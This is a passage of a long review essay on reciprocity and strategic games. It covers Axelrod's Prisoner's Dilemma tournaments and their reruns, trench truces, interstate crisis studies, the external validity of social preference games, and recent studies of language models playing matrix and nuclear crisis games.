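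Axelrod checked whether Tit for Tat depended on this kind of luck. In one test he simulated a long series of tournaments in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to its score. If we do this with equal numbers of Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate and Always Defect, the defectors grow from a third of the population to about 41% by the fifth generation. By then they are running out of cooperators to exploit, and they decline towards extinction while Tit for Tat takes over.

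Harrington, the only program in the second tournament's top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations but was extinct by the thousandth because the programs it exploited had disappeared. Tit for Tat led throughout and was still growing fastest at the end. Axelrod also constructed six hypothetical tournaments by giving more weight to different types of entry, and Tit for Tat won five. These tests are useful but limited, since they only varied the mix of programs that people had already submitted.

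### Other entrants, errors and ways of scoring

Axelrod never claimed that one strategy is best against every possible opponent. He also noticed that a weak program could be a "kingmaker" that determined the order at the top. In the first tournament, one such program was Downing, which estimated whether its opponent was responding to its moves. It initially assumed that the opponent wasn't, so it opened with two defections. Tit for Tat and the runner-up happened to react in a way that led Downing to cooperate, but the other nice programs did not.

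*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores of every match in the first tournament. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.) Tit for Tat scored 597 points against Downing, an eccentric entry, while the program that finished third scored only 158 against it. Downing's presence decided the winner, because without it Tit for Tat's average drops to 498 points and the third-placed program wins with 509.

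Tit for Tat's second victory was more secure. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random moves and the winner can vary. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won about 31%. It plays much like Tit for Tat but can escape cycles of retaliation. The original runner-up, by Danny Champion, came 12th after Knight and colleagues fixed a bug that let information from one match leak into the next.

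Knight and colleagues then added one to four new strategies from a library of 209. Tit for Tat won between 61% and 85% of these tournaments, depending on the number of newcomers. That isn't a severe test, because even four newcomers make up only 6% of the field. When they added all 209, Borufsen's program did best among the original entries, in 16th place. Researchers had trained most of the strategies above it with algorithms instead of writing them by hand. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes another large tournament, which 176 strategies played 50,000 times. Tit for Tat never won.

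A library of strategies is also an arbitrary set of opponents, and a trained strategy has an advantage against the kinds of opponent it trained on, so these tournaments don't identify a better general-purpose strategy. They do suggest that the field in Axelrod's second tournament suited Tit for Tat unusually well. Its programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, and many entrants had designed theirs with Tit for Tat in mind.

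Mistakes cause a different problem. If two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start constant mutual defection. In a long enough match with occasional mistakes, the players spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins.

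When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1% chance of coming out wrong, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated only 61% of the time. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that adding errors is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if they had known about them. But rival governments have to cope with accidents and misread signals, so the tournament with errors is probably the better model of them.

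The ranking also depends on the scoring method. Rapoport and colleagues point out that most sports rank competitors by matches won, which would have put Tit for Tat last in the first tournament. By my count from the match scores, the winner would have been Joss, which actually finished 12th. Joss won 12 of its 14 matches against other programs and lost none. (Rapoport and colleagues give this record to a different program, apparently because two figures in their table are swapped.) Joss plays like Tit for Tat but defects 10% of the time when it would otherwise cooperate. In one match against Tit for Tat, two of these defections set off retaliation that left both programs defecting from round 26 to round 200. Joss won by 241 points to 236, but both would have scored 600 if they had cooperated throughout.

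Axelrod scored strategies by total points rather than by wins, which makes sense for a Prisoner's Dilemma because players who only want to finish ahead have no dilemma. But some rivals do want only that, and governments may care more about relative power than about their own gains. Axelrod's scores don't measure success as these players would define it.

Rapoport and colleagues also split the first tournament into two stages, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, Tit for Tat won only 11.0% of the time, while the original runner-up won 30.0%. This criticism is weaker than it looks, because the runner-up's edge depended on a match of known length, and rivals outside a tournament seldom know when their contest will end. The runner-up defected in the last two rounds, which turned a tie into a win by 600 points to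 595. The eight nice programs together still won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments, so their success depended much less on the format than Tit for Tat's first place did.

### From programs to people

Tit for Tat succeeds only if its opponents notice that it reciprocates and adjust their play. Pool and Grofman, in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 41 West Germans aged 15 to 21, who each played three games of 100 rounds against a computer and kept their winnings. Mutual cooperation paid 5 pfennigs, mutual defection paid nothing, and a lone defector won 8 while the other player lost 3.

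The computer copied the player's previous move with a fixed probability *p* and otherwise did the opposite. A player who always cooperates against it earns an average of 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 3 pfennigs per round, while one who always defects earns 8(1 − *p*). Cooperation pays more when *p* is above 11/16, or about 69%. Pool and Grofman set *p* at either 5/8 or 7/8. A player should always defect at 5/8, which is just below the threshold, and always cooperate at 7/8, which is well above it.

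| How often the computer reciprocated | Average earnings from always cooperating | Average earnings from always defecting | Actual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/8 of the time | 2 pfennigs | 3 pfennigs | 30% |
| 7/8 of the time | 4 pfennigs | 1 pfennig | 48.5% |

Thirty-five of the 41 players cooperated more with the more reliable computer. When *p* changed between the first and second games, most players changed their behaviour in the right direction. This is good evidence that people respond to differences in reciprocity even when they are fairly subtle and nobody points them out.

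But the players responded much less than they should have. Against the more reliable computer, always cooperating earned four times as much as always defecting, yet they cooperated less than half the time. Some players also received a hint, supposedly from a spy in the computer room, that the computer might be following a strategy that depended on their moves. Pool and Grofman expected the hint to help players find the best response. Instead, players cooperated more with both computers after the hint, even though cooperating with one of them was a mistake. Perhaps the hint made players think they were supposed to cooperate.

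The players also knew that their opponent was a machine that would not learn from them, whereas two people can each try to teach the other a lesson, as Alchian and Williams did. Pool and Grofman's experiment therefore supports the claim that more reliable reciprocity brings more cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect a human partner to cooperate as much as the programs in Axelrod's field.

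### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's main real-life example was the Western Front in the First World War. Ashworth's 1980 history of trench warfare, based on letters, regimental archives and interviews with veterans, described many informal truces. In some places, soldiers left the other side's ration parties alone. In others, the artillery fired at the same target at the same time every evening, so the enemy could easily avoid the shells.

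Axelrod treated battalions of about a thousand men as the players. He argued that each side preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, but that at any moment it was safer to shoot to kill, whatever the enemy did. Because the same units faced each other for long periods, this was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and reciprocity could sustain the restraint.

Much of the evidence fits Axelrod's account. German snipers shot holes in cottage walls to show what they could do if provoked. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and those leaving told their replacements about the local arrangements. Soldiers could deceive headquarters about patrols, and one unit kept a coil of German wire so it could send in a piece whenever it needed to prove it had gone out. But headquarters then began ordering raids, and it expected prisoners or casualties as proof. Soldiers could not fake these, and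 the truces collapsed.

Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, describe what Axelrod's theory leaves unexplained. Ashworth estimated that truces held only about a quarter of the time, and they occurred overwhelmingly between non-elite units. The theory doesn't explain why the rest of the front was different. Axelrod himself reported that soldiers often retaliated three times over for a breach. Two programs that did this would never stop fighting after the first defection, so the soldiers must have had other ways to de-escalate.

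One of these may have been goodwill. Axelrod tells of a German who climbed onto the parapet after a salvo and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". He suggested that cooperation had changed the soldiers' payoffs by making them care about each other. That is plausible, but if so, the soldiers, like Deutsch's cooperative players, may no longer have been in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

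Other critics doubt that soldiers on the Western Front were ever in a prisoner's dilemma. The statistician Andrew Gelman asked why anyone should think that shooting was in a soldier's interest, and Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) endorsed the objection. A later post on Good Authority credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the same point in 1986. A soldier who fires may draw fire, and killing one enemy hardly changes the war. If holding fire is safer whatever the other side does, there is no dilemma, and the question is why soldiers fired at all. An obvious answer is that they were ordered to. Still, soldiers threatened retaliation, so they evidently thought the enemy had some reason to shoot, even if only its own orders.

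There were hundreds of these confrontations along the front, enough to test the theory. It implies that truces should have been more common where the same units expected to face each other for longer, even among units of similar quality. Axelrod offered well-chosen illustrations instead of making this comparison. Even if the theory fits battalions well, it explains little about states. Axelrod himself described the war between the governments as close to zero-sum, because the Allies expected equal losses to exhaust Germany first. The soldiers who kept the truces were cooperating against their governments' wishes.

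### Crises between states

The best evidence about states comes from research that began before Axelrod published anything about his tournaments. In *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, Leng and Wheeler (1979) studied 20 serious twentieth-century disputes between pairs of states. They used events data, breaking each dispute into a sequence of actions and classifying each one. From these sequences they sorted the states' strategies into four types they called bullying, reciprocating, appeasing, and trial-and-error.

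Leng and Wheeler found that reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war, especially against a bully. They suggested that it lets the opponent back down without losing face, and that governments everywhere recognise a norm of reciprocity. The result is important because it comes from conduct in real crises and could not have been influenced by Tit for Tat's victories.

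However, twenty disputes is a small sample. Four types of strategy make ten possible pairings, so each pairing had two disputes on average, and the finding about bullies must rest on a handful of cases. States also choose their strategies for reasons that may affect the outcome. A government that expects its opponent to compromise has good reason to reciprocate, while one set on war has good reason to bully. Reciprocating would then be correlated with peaceful outcomes even if it did nothing to cause them.

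Leng (1993) makes this worry more concrete. *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining* found that the states most likely to reciprocate were democracies that were defending the status quo or had already changed it in their favour. Such states may have found it easier to avoid defeat whatever they did. A fair comparison would match them with states that chose to bully but were otherwise similar and in similar positions.

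In *Reciprocating Influence Strategies*, Leng (1993) again found that states which reciprocated were the most successful at ending militarised crises peacefully. This agrees with the 1979 study but is not a fully independent check, because Leng worked on both and used much the same classification. He also noted that most research comparing such strategies still came from experiments and computer programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

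The strategy that worked in these crises also differed somewhat from Tit for Tat. Leng described it as firm but flexible, and thought governments needed to state their intentions openly to avoid being misunderstood, whereas a Tit for Tat player can communicate only through moves. A crisis may also end after a few moves, which leaves a state little time to recover from being exploited once. The state might lose a province, while a program in a tournament would lose 5 points out of several hundred.

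### Reciprocity among the great powers

Crises are rare, so other researchers have studied how states treat each other from month to month. They score each reported action on a scale from very hostile to very cooperative and add up the scores for each period. If state A becomes friendlier after state B does, A may be reciprocating or continuing a trend of its own. Researchers therefore test whether B's past behaviour helps predict A's next move after accounting for A's own past behaviour.

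As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose state A's cooperation each month equals 0.6 times its own cooperation in the previous month plus 0.3 times state B's. If both start at zero and B makes a single concession worth 10 points, A responds with 3 points the next month, 1.8 the month after, and so on, for a total of 7.5 points if B does nothing more. A state playing strict Tit for Tat would respond with 10 points the next month and then stop. State A reciprocates slowly and only in part, so a rival expecting Tit for Tat might take the first month's response for a rebuff.

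Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) examined four decades of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Game theorists, psychologists and researchers working with historical data had all recommended making cooperative initiatives and then reciprocating, and Goldstein and Freeman wanted to know whether real countries behave as theories of reciprocity assume. The three powers did reciprocate, but they also kept doing what they had recently been doing, out of bureaucratic routine. The relationships also affected one another asymmetrically, so a study of Washington and Moscow alone could miss part of what each was responding to.

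The pattern extends beyond the great powers. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* reports a similar analysis of 12 pairs of states and finds that reciprocity was widespread both before and after 1991. A computer classified the events, so a researcher's expectations could not influence how each event was classified.

These studies are better than the trench case because they cover whole periods instead of episodes picked because they fitted. But a common cause can look like reciprocity. If a war in a third country makes A hostile in one month and B hostile in the next, B will seem to be responding to A. And even if every state reciprocates, reciprocating isn't necessarily the best strategy. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to compare how states fared when they reciprocated with how they fared when they didn't, as Leng and Wheeler tried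 to do.

### What survived of the reciprocity finding

Axelrod's best-supported finding is that responding in kind tends to bring more cooperation than exploiting the other side or giving in to it. Nice programs did well in several formats, young Germans cooperated more with a more reliable partner, and states that reciprocated in crises avoided both defeat and war more often. None of this evidence is conclusive alone, and the evidence about states is the weakest, but the three kinds have different flaws and all show an effect in the same direction.

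Tit for Tat is no longer regarded as the best strategy. Its first victory depended on one odd opponent, it does badly when players make mistakes, and it drops out of the top places when the field is large and varied. It also does not describe how the soldiers or the great powers behaved. The soldiers often retaliated threefold, and the great powers responded partly to their rivals and partly out of habit.

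Tit for Tat also never takes a unilateral initiative to end mutual hostility. If two governments followed it exactly and had both been hostile in the previous round, they would stay hostile until one of them made a mistake. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between states. Both the laboratory and the international studies showed that reciprocity generally works if a state combines it with such initiatives.

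## Laboratory play compared with conduct in the field, since 1982

The evidence for reciprocity comes from very different actors: programs in a tournament, young Germans at a computer and governments in a crisis. From about 2000, economists tried a more direct comparison by having people play games for money and then recording how the same people behaved outside the game, for example when a stranger asked them for help.

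### Parallelism and the six objections

The economist Vernon Smith had stated the underlying assumption in 1982. As Naar quotes him, "parallelism" means that propositions tested in the laboratory carry over to "nonlaboratory microeconomies where similar ceteris paribus conditions hold". If a change in auction rules raises prices in the laboratory, it should also raise them in an auction house that is similar in other relevant respects.

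Smith's parallelism concerns whether propositions hold both inside and outside the laboratory, while Naar uses the word for whether people behave the same way inside and outside a game. Suppose talking raises cooperation by 20 percentage points both in a laboratory and in an office, but whether a person cooperates in one does not predict whether they cooperate in the other. Smith's parallelism would hold, yet a researcher who compared individuals would find no correlation. Most of the later studies compared individuals, as Sermat had in 1970, so a weak correlation in them does not refute Smith.

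Smith's wording also leaves open how similar the conditions have to be. In 2007 the economists Steven Levitt and John List listed six ways laboratory conditions usually differ from those outside. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) summarises the list. Participants know that experimenters are watching, and they are unlikely to be truly anonymous. They bring a context to the task that the experimenter can't fully control. The stakes and the participants differ from those in real life. The rules restrict what players can do and for how long.

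Levitt and List were writing about social preference games, which economists use to measure motives such as altruism and trust. The simplest is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Most people give something away in the laboratory. But Naar describes a 2013 field experiment in which people unexpectedly came into money in a similar situation, and none of them gave any to a stranger. This is what we would expect if being watched makes people generous. In other experiments, though, recreational fishermen cooperated more in the field than in the laboratory, and students behaved much the same in a laboratory as online.

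The economist Colin Camerer disagreed with Levitt and List in his 2011 reply, *The promise and success of lab-field generalizability in experimental economics*. Naar also cites Camerer for the view that external validity matters most when the aim is to recommend policies, and quotes another economist's remark that experimental economists "are very active in advising policy makers".

### Seven games and five requests for help

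In the summer of 2012, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez recruited 363 people in London, mostly current and former students, for three sessions on different days of the same week. In the first, they reported how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings.

In the second session they played seven games, each once and with a new partner. There were two dictator games, so that everyone had a turn dividing £10, and two ultimatum games, in which the other player could reject the division. In two trust games, one player could send money to another, who received three times the amount and decided how much to return. In the last game, four players each had £10 and could put any of it into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each pound contributed cost the giver 50p and gave each of the others 50p, which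 made the game a four-person Prisoner's Dilemma. One game, picked at random, determined what people earned.

The third session was a decoy. Participants chose between consumer products, collected £30 in notes and small change, and left one at a time, about three minutes apart. Outside, each met a research assistant who made one of five requests.

| Request | People with usable data | Share who helped or gave |
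|---|---|---|
| Carry two light boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez correlated eight decisions from the games with the five responses, and with the three kinds of donation combined. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three that chance alone would tend to produce. It linked the amount people sent in the trust game to their gifts to the children's charity, and Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez thought it was probably a fluke. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the later published version, gives the count as one in 40, and none after a correction for the number of tests. (Eight decisions and five requests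 make 40 pairs, so the published count probably leaves out the combined donations.)

In 11 of 18 regressions that used several game decisions together to predict a response, the games explained less than 7% of the variation. Even that overstates their predictive power, because in an ordinary regression on 50 people, four columns of random numbers would explain about 8% on average. Game decisions predicted the good deeds people had reported in the first session slightly better, but no correlation was above 0.2.

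The games measured more than noise. Two thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant, and people who were generous in one game tended to be generous in the next. This consistency does not seem to have extended outside the laboratory. Playing all the games in a single session may also have made people look more consistent than they were.

The study was better at ruling out strong relationships than weak ones. With 44 to 73 people per request, a correlation had to reach about 0.23 to 0.30 to be significant, and more for the decisions that only half the participants made. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, the study would have needed about 400 people for each request. The request to carry boxes was a particularly poor test because only six people refused, which left hardly any variation to explain. The combined donations are more informative because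 they came from 180 people, and they showed no significant correlation with any of the games.

Earlier studies had looked more encouraging. Of 26 that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez sorted by result, seven found that games predicted field behaviour, five found that they didn't, and 14 had mixed results. But most compared one game with one kind of behaviour, and researchers may have been less likely to publish a comparison that failed. In the published version of their review, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), 39.7% of the reported correlations were significant and the average correlation was 0.14, according to Wang and Navarro-Martinez's *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (2023). If games and field behaviour were unrelated, only about 5% of the correlations should have been significant by chance, so there is probably some real relationship,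 some selective reporting or both. Even at face value, a correlation of 0.14 means that a game accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's field behaviour.

### Why averaging helps

One decision in a game or one encounter with a charity collector is a poor measure of a person. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, suspected that this explained many of the weak results. They had Belgian psychology students play eight rounds each of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game like the four-person game in London, and a commons game, in which four players decide how much to take from a shared pool. After they dropped people who failed attention and comprehension checks, 178 players remained.

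Players had a new partner or group in every round and learned nothing about the others' choices, much as Nash had recommended in 1950. The payoffs also changed from round to round. Haesevoets and colleagues measured the conflict in each Prisoner's Dilemma with an index that Anatol Rapoport had proposed in 1967. The index is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. As the index fell from 0.8 to 0.2, cooperation fell from about 76% to 50%. Psychologists had found an effect in the same direction in the 1960s.

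The students also answered questions about twelve kinds of helpful behaviour, including giving blood, donating, volunteering, commuting by train and recycling.

| Average correlation | One round, one behaviour | Eight rounds, one behaviour | Eight rounds, all behaviours combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| **Public goods game** | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| **Commons game** | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

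Averaging has this effect because it reduces the role of passing influences, such as mood or a misread payoff, relative to each person's steady tendency to cooperate. Suppose differences in that tendency contribute a variance of 1 to a single choice, and passing influences contribute a variance of 2. The tendency then accounts for a third of the variance in that choice. Averaging eight choices leaves the tendency's variance at 1 but divides the variance from passing influences by eight, to 0.25, so the tendency accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the average.

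Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the share of variance that comes from the tendency. If the tendency has a correlation of 0.19 with giving blood, a single choice will have a correlation of 0.19 × √(1/3) = 0.11, and the average of eight choices will have a correlation of 0.19 × √0.8 = 0.17. These variances are invented, but they match the Prisoner's Dilemma data well. Haesevoets and colleagues calculated a reliability of 0.80 for the eight rounds, and the table shows the same two correlations.

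The calculation also explains why averaging helped less in the public goods game. Players there could contribute any amount, so a single choice revealed more about them than a choice between two options would have. The reliability of the eight rounds was 0.96, which implies about 0.75 for a single round, so there was little noise for averaging to remove.

Averaging more rounds soon stops helping, because the correlation with a single behaviour cannot rise above 0.19, the tendency's own correlation with that behaviour. Even if Haesevoets and colleagues had removed the remaining noise from both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the combined behaviours, the correlation would have been only about 0.35, leaving nearly nine tenths of the variance in helpful behaviour unexplained.

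Haesevoets and colleagues concluded that earlier verdicts on the games had been too pessimistic. They are right if the aim is to learn who is generally more helpful, but their result is of little use for predicting what one person will do on one occasion, which is what a forecast of a crisis requires.

The helpful behaviour in their study was also self-reported, though people who expressed enough interest in giving blood had to leave their name and address. A student who wants to look good may cooperate in the game and exaggerate on the questionnaire. Averaging removes random errors but not this shared bias, and it makes the resulting correlation stronger. The students also answered the questionnaire just before playing, so they may have cooperated to live up to their answers. The London study avoided this problem by holding its sessions on different days and observing what people did.

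In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) relied less on long-term recall. Participants reconstructed their days for two weeks and played three games on seven occasions. The games again predicted single good deeds poorly, but their predictions improved greatly as the researchers combined more days and rounds. The deeds were still self-reported.

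### Making the game more like its target

Wang and Navarro-Martinez changed the game instead in their *Bridging the gap* experiments. A few days after playing, about 300 students in Barcelona met a charity collector as they crossed a university square. In the standard dictator game, the amount players gave another student correlated at 0.21 with what they gave the collector. Replacing the other student with a charity did not raise the correlation. When a separate group had to earn the money by typing strings of characters before deciding how much to donate, the correlation rose to about 0.58. In the final version, played by a third group, an assistant with a bucket stood at the laboratory door and asked for the donation in person, and the correlation was 0.65.

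That correlation is very high, but by then the two acts were nearly the same. Both assistants used the same sentence to ask for money, changing only the name of the charity. The later versions were no better than the standard game at predicting whether students would follow up an email about volunteering. Realism therefore improved predictions for the situation that Wang and Navarro-Martinez had copied, but not for another kind of good deed. The strategy also requires the designer to know the target in advance and be able to copy it, which is much easier for a charity collection than for a nuclear crisis.

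### Games without a stated target

Researchers often don't say what their games are supposed to represent. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, read 52 papers from leading economics journals that used abstract social preference games. Only 34 (65%) named any setting outside the laboratory to which the results might apply. A language model found such a setting in 88% of 433 papers from other journals. Most of the difference seems to come from using a model instead of human readers, since the model found one in 87% of papers when it repeated the analysis of the leading journals.

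The settings that researchers did name ranged from healthcare and taxes to gossip, tattoos and friends splitting a restaurant bill. With so many to choose from, researchers can easily think of an analogy to explain a correlation between play and some behaviour in the field. If they find no correlation, they can say that the game was never about that behaviour.

Navarro-Martinez and Pirla also surveyed 89 people on the mailing list of the Economic Science Association, a society of experimental economists. They combined the answers with the two counts of papers to rank 22 kinds of setting by how closely researchers expect them to be related to the games. Social and household life came first and charity second. Military actions came 17th and international agreements 21st, so the conflicts that had interested RAND are now near the bottom of the list. (The ranking does not cover the Prisoner's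 Dilemma, which researchers might associate more with conflict.)

A list like this could stop researchers from choosing the target behavior after seeing the result, but it records only expectations. The list put charity first for the dictator game, yet the London study found no significant correlation between dictator games and donations, and in Barcelona the standard game accounted for only about 4% of the variation in donations.

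Naar recommends checking that a game resembles the real situation, and that the behaviour outside corresponds to the choice in the game, before comparing the two. For a game about overfishing, how much someone fishes is a better comparison than whether that person belongs to a fishing cooperative. Players may also link an abstract game to a real situation themselves. Many of the Orma, a people in Kenya, treated an abstract public goods game as a *harambee*, a local way of raising funds.

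It also matters whether a study compares individuals or groups. Naar describes a study in which people's play did not predict their own contributions to soil and water conservation, but the average play in their village did. A village's average may reflect shared norms even when individuals are inconsistent. This is mildly encouraging for the study of group conduct, but the players were the villagers themselves, not outsiders playing their part.

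### Students and experienced players

Most laboratory players have been students, who are easy to recruit. In most of the direct comparisons Naar reviews, students were less generous, trusting or cooperative than other adults. Economics students may account for much of the difference, as they did in one study of dictator games. Students differ too, and in one ultimatum game those at a community college made more generous offers than those at a traditional university.

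The comparison with professionals is less clear. Naar cites a 2015 review in which the economist Guillaume Fréchette concluded that students and professionals give broadly similar qualitative results. The few studies of social preferences that compare them directly mostly find students less generous or cooperative, though in an online game set in a virtual world students were more trusting than experienced players. These findings are compatible, because two groups can differ in how generous or cooperative they are and still respond to a change in the same direction. A student sample may therefore be enough to show that communication raises cooperation, but not to estimate how often officials would cooperate.

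Even that use of students needs to be checked for the decision being studied. Fishermen and online players have experience in their own work but not in commanding armies, and Pauly's senior players were more cautious about nuclear weapons than Stanford undergraduates. Volunteers may also differ from people who decline to take part. Few studies report what share of the people they invited took part, and in some that do, it was as low as 2%.

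## Language models as players, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, researchers had language models play matrix games and crisis games much like those of the Cold War. These models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, and they choose a move by writing it out. They are even easier to use as players than students are, because they can play hundreds of games in a few hours and will give a reason for every move.

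### Substitutes for people or subjects of study

Some researchers want language models to replace or supplement human players. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), a CIA article, describes pairing six people with AI agents, each set up to imitate a particular temperament. Other researchers want to know how the models behave, because officials may soon ask models for advice in a crisis.

The two groups often run the same games, but they need different evidence. Suppose a model playing a president launches a nuclear strike. A researcher who treats this as a forecast of a real president's behavior must show that models play as people do and that people in games act as presidents do in office. A researcher studying the model only has to show that it would behave similarly outside the game, which other researchers tested directly in 2025 and 2026.

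Panda and Reddie (2026), who study nuclear crises through games with human players, insist in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who fight wars. League and Dawson (2026), who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, largely agree in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* But they expect teams of people and AI systems to make more and more decisions, which would make the models' behaviour worth studying in its own right.

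### Matrix games

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 studies that compare how models and people play. Models were usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to the predictions of game theory than people were. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Teo worked largely from abstracts, which seldom include the size of a difference, and many of the studies used models that are now several generations old.

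In a 2025 study, Elif Akata and colleagues compared GPT-4 and other models with human players in repeated games. According to Teo, the models did well when a game rewarded self-interest but poorly when it required coordination, as in the Battle of the Sexes. In that game, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. Each might get 2 points for meeting at their own favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other's, and none if they go to different places. Over ten evenings, two players who take turns would then earn 15 points each, while two who always insist on their own favourite would earn nothing.

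In 2025 Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as Axelrod had, but with language models among the players. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) summarises the results, which cover almost 32,000 model decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile opponents, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros called these patterns "strategic fingerprints", a term that suggests a model should play the same way elsewhere.

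In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) changed one condition of a game at a time. In each round the players chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, with payoffs ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Any attack ended the game. Four models each played 20 games under each condition.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
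| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two players who could exchange messages, unknown number of rounds | 42.5% |
| Two players who knew there were ten rounds | 100% |

The effect of messages agrees with the human experiments, in which communication usually raised cooperation. The effect of a known ending agrees better with theory than with human behavior. Alchian and Williams knew they had 100 rounds and still cooperated until round 98. But Chupilkin's models did not follow backward induction exactly, since they played an average of 1.7 peaceful rounds before one attacked. The comparison with Alchian and Williams is also loose because they could punish a defection in the next round, while an attack ended Chupilkin's game.

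Chupilkin claims that models can show whether theoretical mechanisms work as expected in an artificial setting, but does not claim that the results apply to states. The main effects held within each of the four models. But some of the models explained their attacks with explicit backward induction, an argument they could have learned from any game theory textbook.

### Players who have read about the game

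Alchian and Williams played the Prisoner's Dilemma before it had a name, whereas language models were trained on textbooks, experimental reports and moral commentary about it. Their familiarity with published games threatens validity much as players' recognition of 1914 did in the Hermanns' simulation.

Teo argues that a model given a well-known game retrieves the published solution. In this account, people depart from the theoretical answer because their ability to calculate is limited, while the model simply produces that answer. This is consistent with models picking lower numbers than people do in a game where everyone picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two thirds of the average. If the others average 50, the best guess is about 33, but if they reason the same way it is about 22, and so on down to zero, which is the theoretical answer.

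Teo's theory does not fit the Prisoner's Dilemma or the dictator game. Game theory prescribes defection in a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that cooperates 65% of the time is further from the theoretical answer than people are. In the dictator game, a selfish player should give nothing, but GPT-3.5 gave more than people do. Perhaps the model reproduced a moral lesson about cooperation from its training text, or its developers had trained it to be agreeable. Training text contains several answers to the same game, and it is hard to predict which one a model will reproduce.

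A model that reproduces a famous experiment may be repeating a result from its training data, so researchers who want models to replace people should test them on experiments whose results appeared after training ended. They should also compare the spread of choices as well as the average. If half of people give nothing in a dictator game and the other half give £5, a model that always gives £2.50 matches the average but makes a choice that no person made. Teo cites a market experiment in which models varied less than people, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports the same for an idealised race to develop AI.

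If the aim is to study models, the influence of their training data is part of the subject. But a real crisis will not look like a textbook exercise, and a model may act differently when it has no published answer to repeat. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic war games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. They propose starting with an accurate historical scenario and changing it step by step to find how much change it takes before the model stops repeating history.

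Framing is another problem. A study on Teo's list found that the story around a matrix game changed how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all played it, as Eiser and Bhavnani's stories had changed how people played. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis, or asking the same question again, altered a model's decisions.

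Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied only the language. The model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, which was competing for a fictional resource called "oranium." After nine pre-written rounds of escalation, the model had to choose a final move. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching nuclear weapons, which was one reason for using a game. People may also do things in a game that they would not do outside it, so a strike recommended in a game is weak evidence of what a model would recommend outside one.

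### From Rivera to Payne

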